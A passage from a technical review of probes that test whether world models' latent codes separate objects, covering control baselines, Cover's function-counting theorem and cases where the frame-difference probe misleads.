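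They first sorted the pairs by which object had changed. Both the slot model and the contrastive world model had five clusters for the cubes and four for the sprites, though the clusters were less sharp in the contrastive world model. They then sorted the same pairs by action, grouping all pushes along one axis regardless of which cube had moved. With this sorting, the contrastive world model had the clearer clusters. Two changes to the same object were much more alike than two changes of the same type in the slot model, while the two kinds of similarity were nearly equal in the contrastive world model.

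Saanum and colleagues conclude that objects in distributed models are separable but never fully disentangled, because different objects affect overlapping sets of neurons. The red and blue cubes in the two-coordinate toy code overlap in the same way.

They also conclude that the shared code represents actions systematically, but taking absolute values makes the comparison between models unfair. In a slot model with perfect separation, pushing red and pushing blue have a similarity of exactly zero because they change different blocks of the code. In a distributed code, absolute values make even unrelated changes look alike. If the coordinates of two difference vectors come from independent normal distributions, taking their absolute values raises the average cosine similarity from zero to about 0.64. A distributed model could therefore show higher similarity within each action without representing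 actions systematically. It would be better to compare, within one model, pairs that share only the action with pairs that share neither action nor object. The visible action clusters suggest that some real similarity would remain, but the averages reported for each model don't show how much.

### Recovering slots from a distributed code

In another experiment, Saanum and colleagues trained the contrastive world model on cubes, froze its encoder, and trained a new decoder on its codes. The decoder used the Slot Attention architecture, so it had to build each image by adding up separately drawn objects. It reconstructed the scenes accurately and generally drew each cube separately.

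This confirms that the frozen code contains what a network needs to draw each cube. It is weaker evidence that the code represents the cubes separately, because Slot Attention can find objects in ordinary image features without a world model. The new decoder may therefore have done much of the separating. Running it on an untrained encoder's codes would show how much, but Saanum and colleagues don't report that control.

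They also measured how closely the distributed models' codes resemble those of the slot model. For each model, they computed the distances between the codes of all pairs of images, then correlated one model's distances with another's. A high correlation means that the same pairs of images have similar codes in both models. On cubes, 3-body physics and Multi-dSprites, the contrastive world model's correlation with the slot model rose with more data, to about 0.8 on average. The auto-encoders' correlation was much lower and did not rise in the same way.

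A correlation of 0.8 does not show whether each object has its own coordinates, because the measure compares distances, and rotating a code leaves every distance unchanged. A perfect slot code whose blocks were all mixed together by a rotation would still have a correlation of 1 with the original code. The contrastive world model and the slot model also train with the same loss, which may account for much of their agreement. Saanum and colleagues infer from the auto-encoders' low correlation that data has to be paired with a suitable loss.

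### Whether shared codes help

Saanum and colleagues suspect that the overlap is useful. If pushing the red cube changes the code in much the same way as pushing the blue one, what the model learns about one cube could carry over to the other. Their experiments don't test this hypothesis directly. They measured how well the models predict and how similar the difference vectors are, but they didn't vary the overlap while keeping the rest of the model fixed. The slot models also have different dynamics networks and training settings, any of which could explain why they sometimes predicted less well.

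There is some reason to doubt the hypothesis, because slot models can transfer what they learn between objects without overlapping codes. The dynamics network of Kipf and colleagues applies the same weights to every slot, so what it learns from pushing the red cube also applies to the blue one.

In the tests by Kapl and colleagues, one slot model and its undivided counterpart scored within 0.4 percentage points of each other on the hardest new combinations when the question-answering network was large. This result is compatible with sharing being harmless, but it shows no sign of an advantage.

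Multi-dSprites could test this directly with training videos in which the heart never rotates but the other three sprites do. Models with more overlap should then predict the heart's first rotation better. The test should compare several distributed models trained in the same way and, because the sprites differ in shape, be repeated with each sprite as the one that never rotates.

### Tests on newer models

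Saanum and colleagues posted the study in October 2024, and nobody appears to have published a replication or a direct application of their object test to newer video models. The study's encoders are small, and its videos are all simulated. Saanum and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results extend to natural video, and they leave open how vision transformers, other self-supervised objectives, and methods that limit the information in the code would score.

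One proposal is to compare distributed models with larger slot models such as VideoSAUR on natural video. VideoSAUR may be too weak a baseline, since *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) shows that its slots split single objects and mix them with the background in a simple block-pushing task. For a fair comparison, researchers would first need to check that the slots contain whole objects.

The closest later test is by Zhang and colleagues, who used the same kind of task, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface. They encoded 20,000 pairs of successive frames and trained linear regressions to predict how far the agent and the block had each moved. They used signed differences, which work here because reversing a movement reverses the sign of the number that the regression has to predict.

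Their own model is trained to recover the agent's action from the difference between two codes. The correlation between predicted and true movement was 0.995 for the agent but only 0.927 for the block. LeWorldModel, an earlier model without that objective, had correlations of 0.954 for the agent and 0.966 for the block. An average over objects would have hidden this trade-off, which is another reason to report a score for each object. These figures are weaker evidence about separation than the frame-difference probe would provide. The agent moves the block by touching it, so both often move in the same pair, and the regression for the block can partly rely on the agent's movement.

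Some evidence indicates that models which predict codes arrange information in a way that suits linear probes. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares linear probes with nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a video by the most similar labelled examples. The linear probe's advantage was largest for the V-JEPA models. This suggests that particular directions in their codes contain information that overall similarity between codes does not capture.

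The object test is hard to apply directly to such models because the encoders in the 2024 study produce one vector per frame, while large video models usually produce one for each patch of the image. Averaging over the patches is convenient but can discard most of the signal. When Ghorbani used image-wide averages instead of the four-by-four grid, accuracy at spotting impossible events fell from nearly 80 percent to 57.4 percent. A cube that slides from one side of the table to the other may barely change the average, so the object test should keep at least a coarse grid.

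## Checking that the score comes from the learned code

A high score is evidence about what the encoder learned only if nothing simpler could have produced it. The object may already be identifiable from the pixels, the architecture may separate the objects without any training, or the classifier may memorize the pairs. The table lists six controls for these possibilities, in the order a tester would run them. All six use the same pairs and split as the real test. The tester should choose the penalty λ separately for each control, since a value tuned to the trained code would put the baselines at a disadvantage.

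| Control | What the tester does | What it rules out if it scores much lower than the real test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | Always names the most common object | Unequal classes |
| Raw pixels | Trains the classifier on differences between the images | A cue that is already plain in the images |
| Principal components | Trains it on a linear summary of the pixels, as long as the code | A cue that any simple compression would expose |
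| Untrained network | Gives the encoder random weights | The architecture alone |
| Shuffled labels | Assigns the labels to the pairs at random | Luck, and tuning on the test pairs |
| Control task | Gives each possible move a fixed random label | Memorizing individual moves |

### Chance level

Guessing among five cubes gives 20 percent if they change equally often, but the share of the most common class is a better reference because the frequencies may not stay equal. Discarding blocked pushes removes more pairs for a cube that often sits against the edge. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports both figures for several language tasks. In one of them, the classifier decides whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Guessing gives 50 percent, while always choosing the more common answer gives 78.33 percent. All three probing methods in the paper scored exactly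 78.33 percent on a network with random weights, which would look like a finding if compared only with 50 percent.

Accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained linear probes to identify internal states of a language model that lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Only 17 percent of the states in one model did so, so a probe that labelled every state negative would have been 83 percent accurate. They therefore report the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 50 percent on this measure, whatever the mix of classes. For the cubes, the tester can calculate it once per cube, with that cube's pairs as the positive cases.

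A probe can also score above chance by luck when the test set is small. With 500 independent held-out pairs and a chance level of 20 percent, the standard deviation of the score is 1.8 points, so a score of 23 percent is weak evidence that the probe beats chance. Pairs from the same video are not independent, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

### Pixels and principal components

The raw-pixel control skips the encoder and trains the classifier on the absolute pixel differences between two images. Higgins and colleagues included this baseline in their 2017 test, where the classifier predicts which of four factors stayed the same. The classifier scored 45.75 percent on raw pixels, against a chance level of 25 percent.

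Their shapes were black and white, and coloured scenes can be far easier. If a red, a green and a blue cube sit on a black table, pushing the red cube changes only the red values of the pixels, so a classifier that adds up the changes in each colour channel can identify which cube moved every time. An encoder could get a perfect score by preserving this cue. The score would still reflect a property of the encoder, which has to compress thousands of pixel values into 50 numbers, but it wouldn't show that training had separated the objects.

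Principal component analysis gives a fairer comparison because its code can be as short as the encoder's. It finds the weighted sums of pixels that vary most across the images and are uncorrelated with each other. Higgins and colleagues kept the first ten, to match the ten coordinates of their networks' codes. These captured 60.8 percent of the variation in the pixels.

Their main networks were variational auto-encoders, or VAEs. A VAE learns to reconstruct images from a noisy code, and is penalized when the distribution of its codes departs from a standard normal distribution. A β-VAE multiplies this penalty by β, which was 4 here. The right-hand column shows results from a second test in the same paper, which measures how well linear state probes recover the value of each factor, including shape. Guessing would average about 12 percent on this test.

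| Input to the classifier | Score on the 2017 test | Average accuracy of the state probes |
|---|---|---|
| True values of the factors | 100% | – |
| β-VAE | 99.23% | 43.04% |
| Principal components | 84.9% | 41.25% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.58% | 21.77% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75% | – |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14% | 20.39% |
| Independent components | 42.03% | 30.54% |

The ordinary VAE scored 17 points above its untrained version but 23 points below a linear summary of the pixels, which uses no neural network. Comparing it only with the untrained version would have made training look successful. Only the β-VAE's result shows a benefit from training that simple compression can't match. That benefit is about 14 points, its lead over the linear summary, rather than its 55-point lead over the untrained network.

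Position explains much of the result for principal components. State probes recovered the horizontal and vertical positions from them with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for the β-VAE and under 20 percent for the ordinary VAE. The probes recovered rotation from the principal components with only 6 percent accuracy. A component that rises steadily as a shape moves right hardly differs between two images with the same horizontal position, which is the pattern the classifier uses. Two of the four factors in the 2017 test were positions, so a classifier that always recognized those two and guessed between size and rotation would score 75 percent.

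The 84.9 percent score for principal components is a problem for the measure. Higgins and colleagues argue that independent coordinates are not enough for disentanglement, because principal components do not generally line up with the factors. Yet their measure gives principal components a score that many readers would take as a sign of disentanglement. Averaging over many pairs probably contributes to the high score, since Fil and colleagues found that it raised the scores of the older linear methods most.

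For an object test, the baseline should use as many components as the code has coordinates, and those components should come from the encoder's training frames. With 50 or 500 components, the baseline may be stronger than it was with ten.

### An untrained network

Probing an untrained network shows how much the architecture contributes to the score. In the 2017 table, the untrained network scored 19 points above chance, about the same as raw pixels, so the random layers made little difference. The untrained encoders for object videos scored only slightly above chance, which makes the trained encoders' scores stronger evidence of learning.

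Differences in scale could exaggerate the learned code's advantage over a code produced by random weights. Random weights often produce codes that hardly vary between images, and the L1 penalty puts such codes at a disadvantage unless the tester divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Testing several sets of random weights shows how much the baseline score varies.

The untrained network must also have the same number of coordinates as the trained one, since a wide enough random network makes almost any factor linearly readable. If the trained encoder were wider, an effect of width would be mistaken for an effect of training.

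### Shuffled labels and Cover's theorem

The tester keeps the trained code but shuffles the labels among the pairs, so a push of the blue cube may be labeled "red". Accuracy on held-out pairs should fall to chance. Repeating the shuffle a few hundred times gives the range of scores expected by chance, and the score with the original labels should lie well above that range.

The shuffled runs have to repeat every choice the tester made in the real run. Suppose the tester tries 20 values of λ and reports the best accuracy on 100 test pairs. If the 20 classifiers make largely unrelated errors, the best accuracy on random labels could be about 27 percent instead of the 20 percent expected by chance. Running the same search on shuffled labels measures this inflation, which a calculated chance level leaves out.

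On the training pairs, accuracy with shuffled labels can be perfect. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, explains why by counting how many ways of dividing points into two classes a linear classifier can reproduce. Let N be the number of points and D the number of adjustable weights, including the intercept. The count is

C(N, D) = 2 × [1 + (N−1) + (N−1 choose 2) + … + (N−1 choose D−1)]

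For example, there are 16 ways to divide four points in a plane into two classes. A linear classifier has three weights here, two for the coordinates and one for the intercept, so it can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of them.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. If some boundary that separates the old points can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so one labelling of the old points becomes two. Otherwise it remains one. Forcing the boundary through a particular point uses up one adjustable weight, so C(N, D−1) labellings double. This gives

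C(N+1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D−1)

and applying the rule repeatedly, starting from a single point, produces the formula.

When N is twice D, the bracket contains half of the binomial coefficients for N−1, so the classifier can reproduce exactly half of all labellings. A 50-dimensional code with an intercept has 51 weights per boundary, so half of all two-way labellings of 102 pairs are linearly separable. A 500-dimensional code with an intercept has 501 weights, so half of all two-way labellings of 1,002 pairs are separable.

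The share of labellings that are separable drops abruptly around this point. With 50 dimensions, more than 99 percent of random labellings are separable at 80 pairs and fewer than 1 percent at 130. Every labelling is separable up to 51 pairs. The same holds for more than two classes, so with 500 dimensions a classifier for five cubes can fit any labels on 501 pairs.

With a small sample, training accuracy doesn't show whether the score comes from the learned code. A linear probe trained on 400 pairs with a 500-dimensional code could reach 100 percent accuracy on those pairs even if their labels were random. Held-out accuracy detects this because random labels on the training pairs contain no information about random labels on new pairs. With five cubes, a probe that has only memorized its training pairs will score about 20 percent on new ones, which is chance.

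Held-out accuracy can still be too low if there are few training pairs. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training points perfectly would put it in different classes. His formula implies that, for random labels, about a quarter of new points are ambiguous with five training points per weight. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, mention a rule of thumb from linear regression that there should be at least three times as many training examples as dimensions. That would mean 150 pairs for the small codes and 1,500 for the large ones. Plotting held-out accuracy against the number of training pairs is more reliable, because it shows whether the score has levelled off.

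Cover's numbers assume that the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. Difference vectors often violate this assumption. If only ten of a code's 500 coordinates ever change, the classifier has 11 useful weights, and half of random labellings are separable at 22 pairs instead of 1,002. The L1 penalty reduces the capacity further. Cover's numbers are therefore best treated as a warning about how much a linear classifier can memorize. Training a particular classifier on shuffled labels measures its actual memorization.

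### Control tasks

Shuffled labels have no pattern, so no classifier can predict them on new pairs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted random labels that a classifier could learn, but only by memorizing. They worked with ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, and trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from this vector. For the control task, they drew a random part of speech for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. To succeed, a probe has to identify the word and have memorized its arbitrary label.

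Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. It was slightly more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but much better at memorizing random labels. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten raised the selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and is the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't help.

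Selectivity can also reveal differences that accuracy does not. Linear probes had nearly the same accuracy on ELMo's second layer (96.6 percent) as on an untrained version of the network (96.3 percent), but their selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognizing words, while the probe on the trained layer had to use something closer to part of speech.

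For the cubes, single moves can take the place of words. Each of the five cubes on the grid has 40 possible moves. The tester can assign each move one of five random labels and keep that label the same in every arrangement of the other cubes. Each label should go to eight moves of each cube, so that recognizing the cube doesn't help predict the label. A classifier that does well on this task can recognize individual moves, so it could also have learned the real task one move at a time.

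How hard it is to memorize the control labels depends on the length of the code. If the other blocks had no effect, there would be only 200 different difference vectors. By Cover's result, a linear classifier on a 500-dimensional code could then fit any labels for them, so selectivity would be close to zero even for a good encoder. With 50 dimensions, the classifier would usually fail to fit them. The control matters most when the pairs are split at random. If the test moves are all new, the classifier can't have memorized their labels, and the control score should be at chance.

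Li and colleagues object that random labels do not isolate the classifier's contribution. If the control score depended only on the classifier, it would be the same on any code. They tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, before and after replacing its weights with random ones:

| Linear probe on | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | 89.56% | 48.75% |
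| GPT-2 with random weights | 38.84% | 35.76% |

The control score fell by 13 points, so it partly reflects how easily a probe can recognize words from the code. More troubling, their two controls disagreed about one of the three methods they compared. This method trains a short sequence of vectors to place in front of the text, so that the language model itself gives the label. It had the lowest selectivity of the three, but it came first by the random-network control because it did hardly better on that network than always naming the most common part of speech. This suggests that it learns the least by itself.

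The objection also applies to objects. An encoder that represents every move distinctly makes the control task easy, so it has lower selectivity than one that blurs the moves together. Selectivity is therefore safer for choosing between classifiers on one code than for ranking encoders. Running both tasks on both networks, as in the table, is more informative. Training raised the real score by 51 points and the control score by 13, so better recognition of words is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

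### Description length

Another option is to measure how hard the labels are to learn. Barez and colleagues describe a proposal by Voita and Titov (2020) to judge a probe by its description length, a single number that combines its accuracy with its complexity. One standard way to calculate it is to imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the difference vectors. The sender and receiver train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next ones. A label to which the classifier gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send.

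Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each made up of a latent code and a label naming one of five cubes. Without a classifier, each label takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits to encode. If the classifier needs 50 pairs from one encoder before it gives the right cube a probability of 0.95, each label after that takes 0.07 bits, and the total is about 186 bits. If it needs 500 pairs from another encoder to reach the same point, the total is about 1,198 bits. The final accuracy is the same, but the objects are much easier to learn from the first encoder's code.

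The method needs no random labels, so the objection to selectivity doesn't apply. The result still depends on the type of classifier, its penalty and the scale of the code. A misleading cue that is easy to learn also gives a short description, so the method can't replace checking the cues themselves.

### When the size of the change gives the object away

None of these controls reliably catches a classifier that identifies objects by how much the code changes. Suppose that a code has a single coordinate, and that moving three objects changes it by about 1, 2 and 3. Let x be the size of the change, and give object k the score kx − k²/2:

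| Change x | Object 1: x − 0.5 | Object 2: 2x − 2 | Object 3: 3x − 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.5** | 0 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | **2** | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4 | **4.5** |

The right object has the highest score in every row, and this remains true as long as each change is within 0.5 of its usual size. This works because the score, kx − k²/2, equals x²/2 minus half the squared distance between x and k. Since x²/2 is the same for every object, the object with the k nearest to x always scores highest, however many objects there are.

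An encoder with this property could add up the objects' positions, counting the second object twice and the third three times. If every move is one step long, moving an object changes the code by exactly 1, 2 or 3, depending on which object moved. The frame-difference probe then scores 100 percent, even though the code is as entangled as it could be and nobody could recover any object's position from it.

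Giving all objects the same distribution of movements does not ensure that the code changes equally for each object, because in real scenes equal movements can change the image by different amounts. Moving a large cube changes more pixels than moving a small one, and so does moving a cube near the camera rather than one far away. Moving a yellow cube on a white table changes the pixel values less than moving a blue one.

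The simplest check is to train a classifier on the length of the difference vector alone. In the two-coordinate toy code, red pushes gave (0.9, 0.2) and blue pushes gave (0.2, 0.9). Both vectors have length 0.92, so a classifier using only length scores 50 percent, and length can't explain the perfect result. If length alone scored 85 percent and the full vector scored 88, most of the full vector's score might come from length, although its direction could also identify the objects.

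To check whether the classifier relies only on the length of the difference vectors, the tester can sort the pairs into narrow bands by that length and keep equally many pairs of each object in each band. A classifier that still scores well on these matched pairs is using more than length. If the lengths for two objects hardly overlap, few pairs remain, and the test can't show whether the code represents the objects separately or their difference vectors only differ in length.

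Dividing each difference vector by its length keeps all the pairs. In the one-coordinate code, every vector becomes 1, and accuracy drops to one third. With more coordinates, though, noise can make the normalized vectors depend on the original length again. Suppose a second coordinate always changes by 0.1, whichever object moves. The three vectors are (1, 0.1), (2, 0.1) and (3, 0.1). After division, their second coordinates are about 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, and a linear classifier can separate the objects again. The score for normalized vectors is best reported alongside the score for matched pairs.

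### Position and colour

Position can also reveal an object's identity. If the red cube is usually on the left, a probe will identify it well even if the code only registers that something changed on the left. Experimenters can again make every object change equally often in every place, and report the accuracy of a classifier whose only input is the changed object's position, taken from the simulator. This classifier scores at chance when the positions are properly matched.

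Colour is harder to deal with because it may be the only thing that distinguishes the objects. It is the only lasting difference between the five cubes, so if their colours were matched, an encoder that gets a single frame could tell them apart only by position. A reasonable check for such a scene is to report how well a probe identifies the cube from colour alone, using the total change in the red, green and blue pixel values as its input. If these three numbers identify the cube almost every time, a high score for the code supports the claim that it separates changes by colour, but is weak evidence that it represents whole objects.

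In the dataset of four moving sprites, each shape has its own colour, so the label "heart" could stand for the shape or the colour. A better test would be to train an encoder on videos in which every shape appears in every colour, then fit one classifier to predict the shape of the object that changed and another to predict its colour. If only the colour classifier succeeds, the code tracks the colour of a change but not which object changed. Recolouring the sprites only in the test pairs would be easier, but a low score might then only mean that the encoder had not seen such images in training.

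### A baseline that needs no model

The three colour totals are a baseline without a neural network, and a similar baseline has recently changed how some well-known results on language models look. Gurnee and Tegmark had trained linear probes on the internal activity of Llama-2 to predict the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures, and they took the probes' success as evidence that the model represents the real world. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with word vectors, which record which words tend to appear near each other in a large body of text. Each word has one fixed vector, and the vector for a name is the average of its words' vectors, so no model processes the name.

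These averages explained 50 to 59 percent of the variation in coordinates and 42 to 57 percent of the variation in year of death, compared with about 87 and 78 percent for Llama-2. Much of the gap closed when Barenholtz used vectors specific to individual Wikipedia articles, so that two places with the same name no longer shared one. For the items that had such a vector, these vectors explained 79 percent of the variation in coordinates, compared with about 90 percent for Llama-2, and 80 percent of the variation in year of death, compared with 82 percent.

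Word vectors also worked well for claims about inner states. With them, a random sentence about pain scored higher than a similar sentence without pain 85 to 88 percent of the time. The figure was 91 to 100 percent for the language models and at most 73 percent for keyword counts. Word vectors could also be used to identify which of twelve emotions a character felt in stories that never named the emotion, because a story that avoids the word "grief" still contains the words that usually surround it.

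Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack internal models of the world. The Wikipedia vectors have an unfair advantage because they come with the right place or person already identified, and no such baseline can address experiments that change a model's internal activity and observe its behaviour. He advises running the baseline on the same items and then asking what kind of advantage the model has. Llama-2's advantage came mostly from putting places in the right country. The country alone would explain 96 percent of the variation, and within countries Llama-2 ordered places poorly, although better than the word vectors did.

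If colour totals identify 70 percent of the changes to the cubes and the code identifies 85 percent, the tester should check which pairs account for the difference. If those pairs involve two cubes of almost the same colour, the code must distinguish them by something other than colour. If a shadow or a partly hidden cube distorted the colour totals in those pairs, the encoder may only be measuring colour more reliably.

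## Judging whether separable objects are disentangled

A score that passes every control shows that the learned code identifies the changed object. Saanum and colleagues introduce this accuracy as a continuous relaxation of complete disentanglement, which suggests that a higher score means less overlap between objects, but they warn that a perfect score doesn't rule out overlap. A code that keeps objects fully separate can also score at chance.

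### Overlap with a perfect score

Suppose that moving object A changes two coordinates by (0.1, 0.9) and moving object B changes them by (0.9, 0.1). Both coordinates respond to both objects, as in the toy code for red and blue pushes, but accuracy is 100 percent. If the changes are instead (0.45, 0.55) for A and (0.55, 0.45) for B, each object affects both coordinates almost equally, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors rises from 0.22 to 0.98. Accuracy is still 100 percent, because the second coordinate still changes slightly more when A moves and the first changes slightly more when B moves.

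What has shrunk is the margin, the distance from each vector to the classifier's boundary. It drops from 0.57 to 0.07, so a little noise is enough to push a vector across. The table gives the accuracy when independent, normally distributed noise affects each coordinate of the difference vector:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Mild overlap: (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) | Strong overlap: (0.45, 0.55) and (0.55, 0.45) |
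|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 64% |

An encoder always gives the same image the same code, so noise here means variation between pairs. For instance, the code may respond differently to object A when B is next to it. Variation in how far A moves is harmless in this example, because doubling the move doubles both changes and the same coordinate still changes more.

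Adding noise doesn't reliably reveal overlap in a longer code, because small differences across coordinates add up. If the strongly overlapping pair is repeated 25 times to make 50 coordinates, the cosine similarity is still 0.98, but the margin is five times larger, and accuracy at a noise level of 0.1 rises from 76 percent to 99.98 percent. A probe can therefore score high on a code with 50 or 500 coordinates even when the overlap is almost complete.

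Carbonneau and colleagues found the same weakness in the 2017 test by Higgins and colleagues. They built codes directly from known factors and gradually mixed the factors until each was spread equally over two coordinates and each coordinate combined two factors equally. The score stayed perfect throughout, because every factor still had its own combination of two coordinates. Five objects arranged this way would give the difference vectors (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) and so on, which a linear classifier separates without error even though each coordinate is shared by two objects.

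### A missing object with a perfect score

The classifier can identify one ignored object by elimination, as it did with the blue cube, however many objects there are. If four of five cubes each have a coordinate that changes by 1 when that cube moves, the classifier can use those changes as scores and give the fifth cube a constant score of 0.5. It then gets every pair right, including those in which the fifth cube moved, so reporting accuracy for each cube doesn't reveal that the fifth was ignored.

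Only one object can hide like this. If the encoder ignores two cubes, both produce a vector of zeros and the classifier has to guess between them. With K equally common objects, of which the encoder represents c (fewer than K), the best possible accuracy is

(c + 1) / K

For five cubes, that is 100 percent with one cube missing, 80 percent with two missing and 60 percent with three missing. The formula also affects how to read middling scores. An encoder that represented two of four sprites perfectly and ignored the others could score 75 percent, more than the roughly 70 percent that the contrastive world model reached on Multi-dSprites. Accuracy for each object would help in this case, since the classifier could correctly classify at most half of the pairs with an ignored sprite.

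*Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) reports a trained model that did this on the 2017 test. The model, a β-VAE trained on the black-and-white shapes, used three coordinates, for horizontal position, vertical position and size. It had no coordinate for rotation, yet it scored 100 percent on a test with all four factors, because the classifier could choose rotation whenever all three coordinates changed.

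When data have only two factors, a model can score perfectly on this test while capturing only one of them. In *NashAE*, Yeats, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained auto-encoders on 360 simulated current waveforms from a particle accelerator, which differed only in frequency and in the fraction of each cycle that the current was on. Some models learned a single coordinate that captured one factor. They still scored 100 percent nearly every time, because the classifier could identify the fixed factor from whether that coordinate varied. Ordinary auto-encoders with no pressure towards disentanglement did equally well, so the test could not rank the models.

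State probes can reveal that an object is missing from the code. The tester fits a regression that predicts each object's position from the code of a single frame and reports R² for each object. A low R² can also mean that the code represents the position nonlinearly, so it is worth repeating the regression with a small neural network before concluding that the object is absent. Refitting the frame-difference probe without intercepts is a weaker check, because some coordinate may change slightly whichever object moves. The absolute change in that coordinate is then always positive and can take the place of an intercept.

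### Separate objects with a chance score

In the simplest disentangled code, moving A changes the code by (1, 0) and moving B changes it by (0, 1). Rotating this code by 45 degrees turns A's change into (0.71, 0.71) and B's into (−0.71, 0.71). The two directions are still perpendicular, and a linear state probe can still recover both positions exactly. But the absolute difference is (0.71, 0.71) for both objects, so the frame-difference probe scores 50 percent.

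Smaller rotations make the score more sensitive to noise. The table uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each coordinate of the absolute difference:

| Rotation | Cosine similarity of the absolute differences | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 15° | 0.50 | 100% | 99% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 100% | 90% |
| 40° | 0.98 | 100% | 67% |
| 45° | 1 | 50% | 50% |

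More objects can have the same absolute differences. If four objects move the code along (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½), their directions are perpendicular but their absolute differences are identical, so the score is 25 percent.

The probe is linear in the absolute difference, not in the code, so its score depends on the axes and matches neither definition of disentanglement. If disentangled objects need separate neurons, the rotated code and the strongly overlapping code are both entangled and should score low, but the overlapping code scores 100 percent. If separate subspaces are enough, the rotated code should get a perfect score, but it does not get one.

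The absolute values even hide which of these situations applies. Suppose B's change in the strongly overlapping code is really (0.55, −0.45), while A's is still (0.45, 0.55). The absolute differences are the same as before, and their cosine similarity is still 0.98, but the signed changes are perpendicular.

The contrastive world model's loss doesn't favour one set of axes over another, because it depends only on distances between codes, which a rotation leaves unchanged, and the dynamics module can adapt its weights to the rotation. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, describe one way to favour axis-aligned codes. They measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects in YouTube and driving videos, and found that most changes were tiny and a few were large. Their model therefore assumes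 sparse changes, and in practice it penalizes the absolute change in each coordinate. The penalty is 1 for moving one unit along an axis, but about 1.41 for moving one unit diagonally, which changes two coordinates by about 0.71 each. With a squared penalty, both would be 1. They proved that a model with a sparse penalty recovers the true factors, apart from their order and sign, if its assumptions match the data.

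Exact ties are unlikely in a long code with arbitrary axes, which may be why the contrastive model could score near 100 percent without any such penalty. A simple check is to multiply all the codes by a random rotation and refit the probe, repeating this for several rotations. A drop in accuracy means the original axes helped separate the objects, while a rise means they made some of the separation harder to detect.

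Another option, which doesn't depend on the axes, is to give the classifier all the squares and pairwise products of the signed differences. In the code rotated by 45 degrees, the product of the two changes is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and reversing a move doesn't change the product, so accuracy returns to 100 percent. But 50 coordinates produce 1,275 inputs and 500 produce 125,250, so the classifier can memorize far more pairs. Reducing the signed differences to a few principal components first keeps the number of inputs manageable. The classifier still can't detect overlap, since it would also score 100 percent on the strongly overlapping code.

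### Weights and angles

The classifier's weights look like an obvious place to check for overlap. If w_j and w_k are the weights for objects j and k, and i runs over the coordinates, one measure is

overlap(j, k) = Σᵢ |w_ji| × |w_ki| / (‖w_j‖ × ‖w_k‖)

It is 0 when the classifier uses different coordinates for the two objects and 1 when it uses the same ones in the same proportions.

The result depends heavily on the penalty. Suppose each of five cubes has its own coordinate. With an L1 penalty, the classifier gives each cube a positive weight on its own coordinate and zero on the others, so the overlap is 0. With a penalty on squared weights, the weights are in proportion to 0.8 on the cube's own coordinate and −0.2 on each of the others, and the overlap rises to 0.55 for the same perfectly disentangled code. Counting only positive weights brings the overlap back to 0 in this case but fails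 on the strongly overlapping code, where the classifier gives A a positive weight on one coordinate and B a positive weight on the other, so the overlap is wrongly 0. The weights show how the classifier tells the objects apart, not where the code represents them.

Angles between subspaces come from the code itself. For each object, the tester collects the signed difference vectors and finds the few perpendicular directions that account for most of their variation. If U_j and U_k are matrices with these directions as columns, the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces are the singular values of

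U_jᵀ U_k

When each object moves the code along a single direction, this reduces to the angle between two lines. It is 90 degrees for the rotated code, 77 degrees for the mild overlap and 11 degrees for the strong one.

Angles depend on how the code is scaled, though not on the choice of axes. If the objects' positions are independent and equally variable, whitening the code (rescaling it so that it varies equally in every direction) changes the angle from 11 degrees to 90. Whitening doesn't change the information about the objects, so the tester should always report how the code was scaled. Higgins and colleagues define disentanglement in terms of independent subspaces, which don't have to be perpendicular, so even the code with an angle of 11 degrees can count as disentangled. A small angle mainly means that a little noise can make the two objects hard to tell apart.

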